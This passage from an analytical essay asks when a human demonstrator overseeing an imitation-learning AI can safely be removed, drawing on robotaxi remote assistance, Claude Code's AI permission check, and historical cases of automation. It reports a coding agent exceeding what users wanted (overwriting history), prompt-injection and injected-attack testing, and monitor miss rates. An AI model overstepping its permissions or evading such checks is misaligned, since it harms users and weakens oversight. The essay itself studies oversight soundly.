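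Even under the stricter limit, the teacher often stayed silent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly ignore a student like this in even one of 22,000 real conversations. The trained teacher's behaviour was therefore probably much further from that of real people than from the copy's. A stand-in that only answers queries doesn't search for reward, so the experiment is a warning mainly about systems that optimise against a copy.

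Shared errors endanger the imitator more directly, because they can turn a query that would have exposed a false model into evidence against the correct one. In the account-closing example, suppose the correct model has 99.9% of the weight and the false model has 0.1%. If the real clerk answers and approves the refund, the false model's weight drops to zero. If a stand-in with the same fault as the false model answers and closes the account, each model ends up with about half the weight. After a second such answer, the false model has 99.9%.

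The risk is greatest if the stand-in and the imitator learned in similar ways. In the 2021 discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that models from the same basic training process probably behave very similarly, and are likely to become more alike as networks grow. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking how well they agree. But if Hubinger is right, the networks may agree even when they are wrong.

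A stand-in could avoid some of these problems by being as cautious as the imitator. The 2024 paper proves that a system close to a cautious imitator is at least as close to the human, as long as the correct model stays in the top set. But a cautious stand-in would leave some queries unanswered when its own models disagreed, so it would still need a person to ask.

### When removal does little harm

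The travel agency's demonstrator could probably leave after the first quarter of a run. By then nearly all the wrong models have dropped out of the top set, so θ_q is close to zero and rescaling changes almost nothing. This works because the same three clients keep making the same kind of request. If a fourth client arrived or someone's tastes changed, the original problem would return, and the demonstrator would no longer be there to solve it.

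The same is true of any task with a small, fixed number of situations. As Plaut and colleagues point out, a learner with enough time can ask about every one of them. Once it has, the person has nothing left to add. They argue that exactly the same situation never occurs twice in the real world, so the learner has to rely on similar ones.

The assumption about similar situations limits the risk added by copying the mentor's action from an earlier case. If L = 1 and every new case is within 0.0001 of one the mentor has answered, copying adds at most 0.0001 to the risk on each step, or ten percentage points over 1,000 steps. That is acceptable for restaurant bookings but not for surgery. The system must also recognise when a case is further away, and have a safe action to take then.

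Removal also matters less when the firm can repair every mistake. A wrong refund, for example, costs some money, and the clerk can correct it the next day. The operator can then compare the average cost of errors with the cost of asking the human, and a guarantee about rare disasters adds little.

Finally, the models may disagree only about things that don't matter. If every action that any top model might take is acceptable, the imitator can choose among them at random. For example, the demonstrator doesn't need to stay on call to decide whether a restaurant should look good on Instagram, unless a client would leave over it.

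## What has happened in systems that already ask humans for help?

No commercial system uses Cohen and colleagues' provable design, so no firm has yet had the chance to raise α or let a demonstrator go. The closest comparisons are robotaxis, which ask remote staff for guidance, and coding agents, which ask their users for permission, though both differ from the imitator in several ways. Companies in both fields have cut human help per car or per command, and some have published figures.

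| | Imitator | Robotaxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a question | Its top models disagree | Its software finds the situation ambiguous | It wants to run a certain kind of command |
| What the person provides | The action itself | Information or a suggested path | A yes or no to the agent's proposal |
| What happens without an answer | It waits | It keeps driving or pulls over | It waits |

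Robotaxis and coding agents are not designed to imitate the people who answer their questions. These cases are therefore better evidence of what firms do when questions cost money than of how safe an imitator would be once it asked less or stopped asking.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

When a robotaxi's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, a person at a screen in an operations centre. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents don't drive the cars or monitor them between requests. An agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car's software decides whether to follow it.

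In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for about 43 cars, and about 106 seconds of agent time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. At the $60 an hour used in earlier examples, the agents would cost $1.76 per ride. Waymo probably pays much less than that, because about half the agents work in the Philippines.

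Waiting for an answer is also less of a problem for a driverless vehicle than for the imitator, because the vehicle can keep driving or stop somewhere safe. Interiano (2026) told the US senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers, one of Aurora's driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote in its own letter to Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. The cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, which is practical because most questions don't delay them.

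Chinese robotaxi companies have been quickly raising the number of cars per remote operator. Chinese regulators long required roughly one operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to a newsletter republished by Human Progress. WeRide (2026) told investors that it had gone from 10 cars per person in 2024 to 40, "making labor cost marginal". Its competitor Pony.ai went from 20 to 30, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on robotaxi economics. Longport reported that Wang Haojun of Pony.ai named this ratio and fleet size as the keys to expansion.

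| | Cars per person | Cost per car-hour at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Chinese rule | about 3 | $20.00 |
| WeRide, 2024 | 10 | $6.00 |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20 | $3.00 |
| Pony.ai, 2026 | 30 | $2.00 |
| WeRide, early 2026 | 40 | $1.50 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | about 43 | $1.40 |

The companies may count differently. Waymo's figure, for example, includes cars that are parked or charging. But the last column supports the earlier point that a shared team removes most of the standby cost. At these wages, WeRide saved $4.50 per car-hour by going from 10 cars per person to 40, and going from 40 to 80 would save only another 75 cents. A company that has already reached 40 would save little more by removing its last few agents.

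One person can cover more cars if the cars drive better, if each answer takes less time, or if the cars ask only when their confidence is lower than before. A higher ratio of cars to people therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has loosened the threshold for asking. Waymo credits better driving software for a large fall in requests per mile, and expects to adjust its staffing as the rate keeps falling. To check Waymo's explanation, an outsider would first need to know how often the cars ask.

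### A trade secret

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to find out how often their vehicles ask for help. All seven refused to disclose this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. It also declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles, although the 70 agents and 3,000 cars it disclosed the same day give a rough estimate. May Mobility replied that companies don't measure these sessions in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead.

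May Mobility has a point, since a request at Waymo may be a routine check that the car settles by itself, while one at another company may mean that the car is stuck. Even so, competition gives every firm a reason to hide its request rate, which could show that its cars had been set to ask for help less readily. If the rate were public and fell from ten to five requests per 1,000 miles, a regulator would still have to know whether the cars asked in the same situations as before.

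The companies were more willing to say how long a message takes to travel between a vehicle and an agent. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds normally and 500 at worst, while Motional reported 300 from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no federal standard covers remote assistance.

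For a system that asks questions, these delays matter less than the time a person takes to think. Waymo says its requests are answered within seconds on average, so an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference. The delay would matter much more if the person were steering the car. Tesla allows remote steering as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour, and only if the car is nearly stationary when the operator takes over.

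### The wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its stop arms out. The car asked a human agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers passed the same bus illegally.

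Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. But the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the error. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it.

The car was safer before it asked, because the human's chance of error, h, was higher than the machine's, p. Under the extended form of Chow's rule, (p − h) · D > c, asking would not have been worthwhile even if the burden of asking, c, had been zero. One case can't show how often this happens. The NTSB doesn't report how many similar questions agents answered correctly, and Austin's school district has reported several other Waymo cars passing stopped buses.

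An imitator's guarantee would have given no protection here, because it covers only how closely the imitator's behaviour matches the demonstrator's. The imitator would also have given more weight to models that predict going next time. The agent might well have stopped if they had been driving the car in Austin. Answering a question about a scene on a screen is a different task from driving through it, and an imitator trained on such answers learns how the person responds to a screen rather than how they drive.

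### When a third of San Francisco lost power

Waymo came closer than other firms to openly loosening its threshold for asking for help after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars treat a traffic light that has gone dark as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. With power out in nearly a third of the city, many cars asked at about the same time. The queue delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

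The earlier queueing calculation leaves out this kind of surge. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

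Waymo paused its service during the outage, then began updating the whole fleet so that the cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It gave two reasons, which have different implications for safety. First, the update gives each car information about regional power cuts, so the car has better grounds for deciding that a dark traffic light has simply lost power. Better information is also what should reduce the imitator's queries. Second, Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A bigger fleet makes questions harder to answer without making dark junctions any safer, so this reason does loosen the threshold for crossing without asking.

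The change may still have been right. A car stopped in a junction for minutes is a hazard and can block a fire engine. Waymo's evidence was that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. Even if every crossing went perfectly, the accident rate could still be as high as one in 2,300, at 95% confidence by the rule of 3/n. Agents also approved some of those crossings, so the record doesn't show how the cars would do without approval.

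Zoox handles a shortage of answers differently. The company told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are, and that it can call in more people, shift requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to customers. Taking cars off the road means the company provides fewer rides, but it doesn't change the threshold for asking for help. It works best when requests rise slowly, because cars already in traffic still need answers.

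### Tesla's monitors

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin at first carried an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Unlike a remote agent, such a monitor can step in when the car has high confidence in a wrong decision and so doesn't request help. If the monitor is removed and the remote staff remain, they can prevent only mistakes that the car flags as possible.

*More On Robotaxis* (DSHR, 2026) cites press reports that Tesla's monitored fleet crashed nine times in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or once every 55,000 miles. Tesla has since started running cars without monitors. In the summer of 2026, its head of AI software said that these cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents".

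At the monitored fleet's crash rate, about seven crashes would be expected in 380,000 miles, and the chance of none would be around one in 1,000. If Tesla counted every crash, the cars had improved a great deal or were driving easier routes. But Tesla decides what counts as notable, and minor crashes may not qualify. Even if Tesla left out no crashes, the record is consistent with a crash every 127,000 miles. According to the same press reports, human drivers crash once every 200,000 miles if unreported crashes are included, so the unmonitored record is too short to show that the cars are as safe as people.

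Tesla has also made the change harder to reverse. In early September 2026, its Cybercab, which has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin. According to Huxiu, 45 of the 420 self-driving vehicles Tesla had registered in Texas were Cybercabs. Tesla could put a monitor with a stop button in a Cybercab, but the monitor would take up one of the two seats and couldn't drive the car.

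### Users who stop checking

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. For most of its history, it asked permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user changed the settings. Answering each question takes the user's own time.

Many users of these systems stop approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over the same span, the rate at which people interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching the agent and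 stepping in.

Trust is only one possible explanation. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken time to set the product up as they wanted it. Claude also kept asking questions itself, and Anthropic found that on the hardest tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026, half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. It also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. It announced that from 14 August, an AI check would replace the user's approval of each action as the default for individual subscribers and small teams. Large organisations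 kept the old default for the time being.

### How the AI check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode's check as a substitute for a human approver. Reading files and editing files within the project need no check. For almost everything else, an AI model first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons at length before making a final decision. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

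When the check blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If no user is present at that point, the program stops.

The second look is meant to reduce interruptions, but it has a drawback. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

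| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the AI identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check tends to fail at predicting what a particular person would want, and an imitator's stand-in would have to do that well.

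### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence for the switch is an experiment with 1,053 testers it hired through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about. At one point, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

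The testers refused dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The AI check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI's rate did not change.

The published counts also show how much a person would add to the AI check.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
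| AI blocked | 137 | 800 |
| AI allowed | 6 | 110 |

The AI missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both the AI and the testers would have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%. A tired human is therefore a poor backup for the AI, at least when the person has to read every prompt. The experiment didn't test a person who sees only a few selected prompts, as the imitator's demonstrator does.

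The testers were paid to guard somebody else's test files, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer working on their own company's database, and 13.6% may be too low for real users. The 97% approval rate among real users, which Anthropic offers as further evidence of inattention, is weak support because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

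Anthropic also looked at real sessions flagged by its safety systems. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The claimed gain in output has the same problem. Among business customers who adopted the feature, those using it delivered about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). But people who hand more work to an agent may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

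Anthropic sells the product, and it chose which results to publish. Two outside organisations took part in the testing, one of them on commission. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret for the second round, which makes the improvement more credible.

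Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and files. None of 720 attempts succeeded with the AI check on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the check, so nearly all the protection came from the models. By the rule of 3/n, no successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.4%, which is higher than 0.09%, so the result can't show that the check made any difference.

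The experiment with paid testers is still fairly strong evidence that the AI check is an improvement for people who click through every prompt. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to explain easily by the testers' lack of motivation, and many real users had already turned the prompts off. But Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews each action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

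### Approving is not demonstrating

These results don't show that an operator should replace the imitator's demonstrator with an AI too, because the testers only approved or refused what a machine had proposed, while the demonstrator chooses the action herself. A developer who absent-mindedly approves a command to delete a database would almost never type that command unprompted.

Suppose a developer would type a dangerous command once in 100,000 actions, and a coding agent proposes one once in 1,000. The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment would then give the following results.

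| | Dangerous commands run per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|
| Developer types everything | 1 |
| Imitator, with the developer answering queries | at most 2 |
| Coding agent with the AI check | 11 |
| Coding agent with an inattentive approver | 86 |
| Coding agent with no check | 100 |

The AI check lets through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the inattentive approver, but 11 times as many as the developer would have typed. The imitator's figure comes from Theorem 5 and holds only while the correct model is in the top set. The ranking depends on the invented rates. For example, an agent that proposed a dangerous command only once in 100,000 actions would, with the AI check, run fewer dangerous commands than the developer working alone.

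A system also learns very little from approvals. If a person says yes 97% of the time whatever the prompt, an imitator that learned from those answers would mostly learn that the person says yes. Each answer would carry at most about 0.19 bits of information on average, so it would take at least five to match one answer worth a full bit.

People do pay attention to some questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. A plan gives the user a choice about how to do the job, and correcting it comes closer to showing what the user would have done. Firms could therefore drop most command prompts and still ask a person the questions that people answer with care.

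## What happened when human operators were removed from older machines?

Telephone exchanges, lifts, locomotives and airliners have longer histories than robotaxis and coding agents, which are too new to show what happens decades after a firm stops asking people for help. In all four older cases, a worker stayed for decades after a machine could do much of the job, and removing that worker caused little visible harm. But other people usually took over some of the hard cases, and none of these machines had been learning from the worker it replaced.

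### Telephone operators

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the US network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why replacing the operators took almost 90 years from Strowger's invention.

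AT&T tested automatic telephone switches in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor improved the service. By 1917 the switches could match human operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T began recommending them for large cities.

Besides connecting calls, the operator timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. Replacing her required new telephones, directories and accounting methods, and sometimes new buildings. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits.

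Feigenbaum and Gross model this with a central task that is part of every activity in the firm. Automating one task saves α/2 per activity, and using the same technology for linked tasks saves a further β. If an activity would otherwise cost 1, its running cost is

- 1 − β with no automation
- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the central task
- 1 − α − β if it automates everything

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the costs are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. (This α is unrelated to the imitator's caution setting.) Replacing only the operator would leave the firm worse off, but replacing her and everything around her would save money if the equipment were cheap enough. A demonstrator with many other duties would be similarly hard to remove, but one who only answers queries no longer has that protection.

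Large cities switched to dialling first because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly switched, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. But some small independent companies also automated early, because of the standby cost: they served rural areas where it was difficult to staff a switchboard around the clock.

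AT&T had little competition, so no autonomous rival forced it to act, but it was growing so fast that it feared running out of qualified operators. Its engineers expected switching machines to cut the number needed by 70–80%. In the smaller cities that switched before 1940, the number of operators fell by nearly half. Those who stayed handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, and were older on average. AT&T had automated the routine calls and kept people for many of the difficult ones, much as an imitator is meant to ask its demonstrator only about difficult cases.

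Most of the measured harm fell on the telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that those who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later. Later generations of young women found other jobs.

### Lift attendants

A lift attendant worked the controls, lined the car up with the floor and opened the doors. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* dates the first lifts without attendants to the 1890s. They served private houses and, later, small apartment buildings. In the second part, the lift historian Lee Gray writes that engineers at the lift manufacturer Otis completed one of the first automatic traffic control systems in early 1925.

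Attendants nevertheless kept their jobs for decades. Some lifts still needed them, and they made passengers feel safe, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*. Gray, quoted by Gizmodo, says people would walk into a driverless lift, look around and walk straight out to find the operator.

Popular accounts credit a strike in New York in September 1945 with ending this distrust. It kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes, according to Gizmodo. Otis had finished its automatic lift system 20 years earlier, although *The Strike That Automated Passenger Lifts*, a lift company's blog post, claims that manufacturers started working on automatic lifts only after the strike. Attendants had already won a big strike in 1934, as *Skyscraper Strike Ends* (1934) reported, and they kept their jobs.

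New York still had 35,000 attendants in 1950. By 1963 it had 10,000, according to their union's president in a news report reposted by Realtime1960s (1963). The number fell by about 9% a year, which looks more like owners gradually replacing old equipment than a sudden reaction to a strike. But the strike probably showed owners the risk of depending on attendants. If 15,000 of them walked out, as the blog post says, each one kept about 100 office workers from their desks. A demonstrator who answers queries for thousands of systems could have even more bargaining power, which would give her employer another reason to replace her.

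Manufacturers replaced the lift attendant's safety work with bumpers, automatic stopping and an emergency stop button. A telephone let trapped passengers reach someone outside the lift, so people still handled some of the exceptions. These devices work partly because a lift can usually stop safely when something goes wrong, and the passengers can wait.

The attendant had also given passengers some protection, though this wasn't part of the job. In 1963, some young women in New York refused to enter an empty automatic lift and waited until about half a dozen people were inside. Some newer buildings installed television cameras. No police figures showed that crime had risen, but passengers had lost a protection that a test of the machinery wouldn't have measured.

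### Locomotive firemen

The fireman on a steam locomotive fed the fire. US railroads ran some electric locomotives without firemen as early as 1910, and some diesels in rail yards in the 1920s, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel President Reagan appointed to examine the dispute over these jobs. But in 1937 the firemen's union won a national agreement that put a fireman on most diesels.

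This promise cost the railroads very little at the time, because they had only 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives. Six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. Once diesels had replaced steam, the same promise covered tens of thousands of jobs.

By then the railroads were losing business to trucks, buses and planes. They claimed unnecessary jobs of all kinds cost them $500 million a year, according to Time's *Railroads*. The union replied that a fireman kept watch, made repairs on the move and could take over if the engineer (the driver) collapsed. A presidential commission concluded in 1962, after 13 months, that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. The two sides still couldn't agree, and in August 1963 Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration to prevent a national strike.

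The arbitrators allowed railroads to phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The union could choose up to 10% of the jobs in each district to keep. The arbitrators rejected the charge that firemen did nothing, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a later case, but found that trains rarely needed them as lookouts. Firemen were still necessary on yard engines without a working dead-man control, which stops the train if the engineer is incapacitated.

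Railroads cut about 18,000 firemen's jobs in roughly two years and paid $36 million in severance, according to *Bangor and Aroostock R. Co. v. Brotherhood of Loc. F. & E* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1966). That was more than half of the 33,000 firemen *Time* had counted in freight and yard service. Railroads argued that the head brakeman, who already rode in the cab, could provide any other help the engineer needed. Engineers who worked without a fireman received extra pay, which reduced the railroads' savings.

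State laws slowed the removal of firemen from trains. Full-crew laws set a minimum number of workers on certain trains, and railroads told Congress that such laws in 13 states protected 25.9% of firemen's positions in freight and yard service. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co.* (1966) that the arbitration award did not override these laws. Washington and Oregon repealed theirs. New York repealed two of its three in 1966 but kept the one that required a fireman in the cab. Arkansas voters had rejected a repeal in 1958, and the Supreme Court upheld the state's laws in 1968.

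Nobody established whether the cuts were safe. Railroad accidents increased between 1964 and 1966, while crews were shrinking. A lower court pointed out that accidents had already been increasing before the award, and called it "pure speculation" to connect the increase with crew size. The Supreme Court found the evidence inconclusive and left it to legislatures to decide how much safety was worth paying for.

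About 5,000 firemen's jobs remained in 1985, when Emergency Board No. 208 recommended eliminating them as the firemen left. The union objected that railroads drew their engineers from the firemen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. Even if a fireman did little to help run the train, the job gave the railroad someone who could later drive one.

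### Flight engineers

Early jet airliners usually carried a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems while two pilots flew. Boeing designed the 737 of the late 1960s for a crew of two, but United Airlines, under pressure from pilots, flew it with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the pilots' union wanted a third person who could help if a pilot became incapacitated or the crew had too much to do, for example after an instrument failure.

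In August 1980, the US aviation regulator approved the new DC-9-80 for a crew of two. Pilots threatened to walk out, and the government agreed to an independent review. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) examined that approval and the plans for two-person crews on the Boeing 757 and 767. After four months, it reported that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

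The task force considered the crew's workload and the record of jets that already flew with two people. That record was much better evidence than the railroads had. If 500 jets each made six flights a day, they would make about 1.1 million flights a year. Three years without a fatal accident would then show, at 95% confidence, that the fatal accident rate was below one in a million flights. Airlines also flew the 737 with both crew sizes, so investigators could compare the same aircraft with and without the third crew member.

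Airline flying has become much safer since 1981, so removing the flight engineer is unlikely to have caused a large increase in accidents. This doesn't prove that the flight engineer was useless, because engines, warning systems and pilot training also improved.

A third crew member didn't always help. In 1972, the three-person crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became preoccupied with a faulty indicator light and didn't notice that the plane was descending. It crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing about 100 people. An anonymous poster in the forum thread *UAL Thinking???* recalled a study in which third crew members added distraction, but this is weak evidence because the poster gave no source.

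In other emergencies, extra people were useful. In 1989, a United DC-10 lost the hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. The crew of three steered by adjusting the power of the remaining engines, with help from an off-duty instructor who happened to be on board. Of the 296 people on the plane, 184 survived the crash landing. On newer jets, automatic systems monitor the equipment and two pilots handle the rest. An average accident rate can't show how often a third person would have made the difference in such an emergency.

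### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. Staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves and could get payslips from employers. From 2015, the welfare agency increasingly asked recipients to explain them. If recipients didn't provide enough information, the agency divided their annual income evenly across the year.

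Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job. They correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which they received benefits. Averaging spread their earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$13,000.

This made reviews much cheaper, and the agency went from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement with the victims and recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would require a change in the law. The commission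 also found that the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

Under Robodebt, the agency still sent people questions, but they often no longer had their old payslips, and the agency treated silence as a reason to act. An imitator that acts by default when nobody answers has the same weakness. The agency could also count the claimed debts as savings for years, while the people it accused paid for the mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect too little checking in this situation.

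### Evidence before removal

| | When a machine could do much of the job | Evidence before removal | What handled the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | By 1917 in large cities | Tests of speed and accuracy | The remaining operators |
| Lift attendants | 1890s in small buildings, 1925 in large ones | Decades of use in small buildings | Safety devices and a telephone |
| Locomotive firemen | 1920s in some yards | Disputed | The rest of the crew and the dead-man control |
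| Flight engineers | Late 1960s | Years of flights with two people | Two pilots and automatic monitoring |
| Robodebt reviewers | Never, using averages | Legal advice against it | The people accused of owing money |

Three of the older machines had a substantial record before most of the workers left, partly because removal was slow. The reasons for the delay often had little to do with caution. AT&T had to reorganise its business, building owners had nervous passengers, and pilots threatened to strike. An operator who wants to remove a demonstrator may face none of these obstacles, since raising α means changing one number.

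Competition is a poor explanation for when firms removed their operators. AT&T had hardly any rivals when it replaced its operators, while railroads that were losing business to trucks kept their firemen for decades. All of these firms had a reason to remove people to save money, but unions, laws and the difficulty of changing the rest of their operations largely determined when they could.

Only the lift lost all its operators. The fireman and the flight engineer were assistants, and after they were gone the person in charge stayed to deal with the unexpected. *Single-pilot airline operations* notes that international rules still require two pilots on large airliners. An imitator's demonstrator makes the decision when the machine can't, so removing her is more like removing the pilots than removing the flight engineer.

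### The cases people remember

People remember lift attendants and locomotive firemen because those jobs disappeared. A list of vanished jobs can't show how often removal succeeds, because it leaves out the jobs where firms tried a machine and went back to people, or never thought it safe to try. It also makes removal look faster than it is. If ten jobs disappeared after 50 years and 90 others still exist after 80, an average based only on the ten would be 50 years, even though the other 90 have already lasted longer.

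Robodebt has the opposite bias, because it is famous for the harm it did, and royal commissions don't investigate most small changes to office software. These five cases show several ways removing a person can go well or badly, but we can't use them to estimate the odds for the next system.

AT&T knew how to automate local calls but still kept operators for emergencies. This example compares tasks within one firm, so it doesn't depend on which jobs became famous. It supports keeping people for unusual cases even after the routine ones are automated.

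### When the worker is also the teacher

Strowger's telephone switch didn't learn from operators, so it worked just as well after they left. Engineers could test it without asking an operator what she would have done. If the caller dialled 4821 and another number rang, the machine was wrong. But an imitator is correct only if it does what its demonstrator would do. Once the demonstrator leaves, the imitator stops learning about her, and nobody can measure how much its choices in a new situation differ from hers.

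Lifts have run safely without attendants for decades, but that is poor evidence that an imitator would remain safe without its demonstrator. A lift keeps making the same few movements between the same floors, and when a new kind of fault appears, engineers can redesign the lift without consulting a former attendant. They would need the demonstrator to correct an imitator's subtler mistakes.

The union's argument about firemen does apply to imitators. If an imitator handles all the routine bookings, junior staff no longer get the practice they need to replace the demonstrator when she retires. A railroad could train engineers directly. The agency could train a successor too, but the successor would make somewhat different choices, and the imitator would have to ask more questions to learn them.

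An operator could also run a comparison like the one airlines made possible with the 737. The demonstrator could keep answering queries for a randomly chosen half of the clients while the imitator acted alone for the rest. If clients served by the imitator alone began leaving twice as often, the agency would have good evidence that the demonstrator was still needed. Such a trial can catch common mistakes that show up quickly, but a clean result, like any clean record, would offer no protection against a treacherous model.

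## Could a law keep the human in place?

A firm that pays for a human demonstrator can lose customers to an autonomous rival. A law that made every firm pay for one would prevent firms from undercutting each other by letting the demonstrator go. Laws already keep a second person on American freight trains and in European airliner cockpits. The best-known laws on automated decisions would do much less to keep an imitator's demonstrator in place, because they don't control when a machine has to ask.

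### Two people on a freight train

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor manages the train and deals with unusual problems. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety agency, made two the legal minimum, with exceptions. Six railroads and two trade groups challenged the rule. On 11 August 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected all their arguments by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

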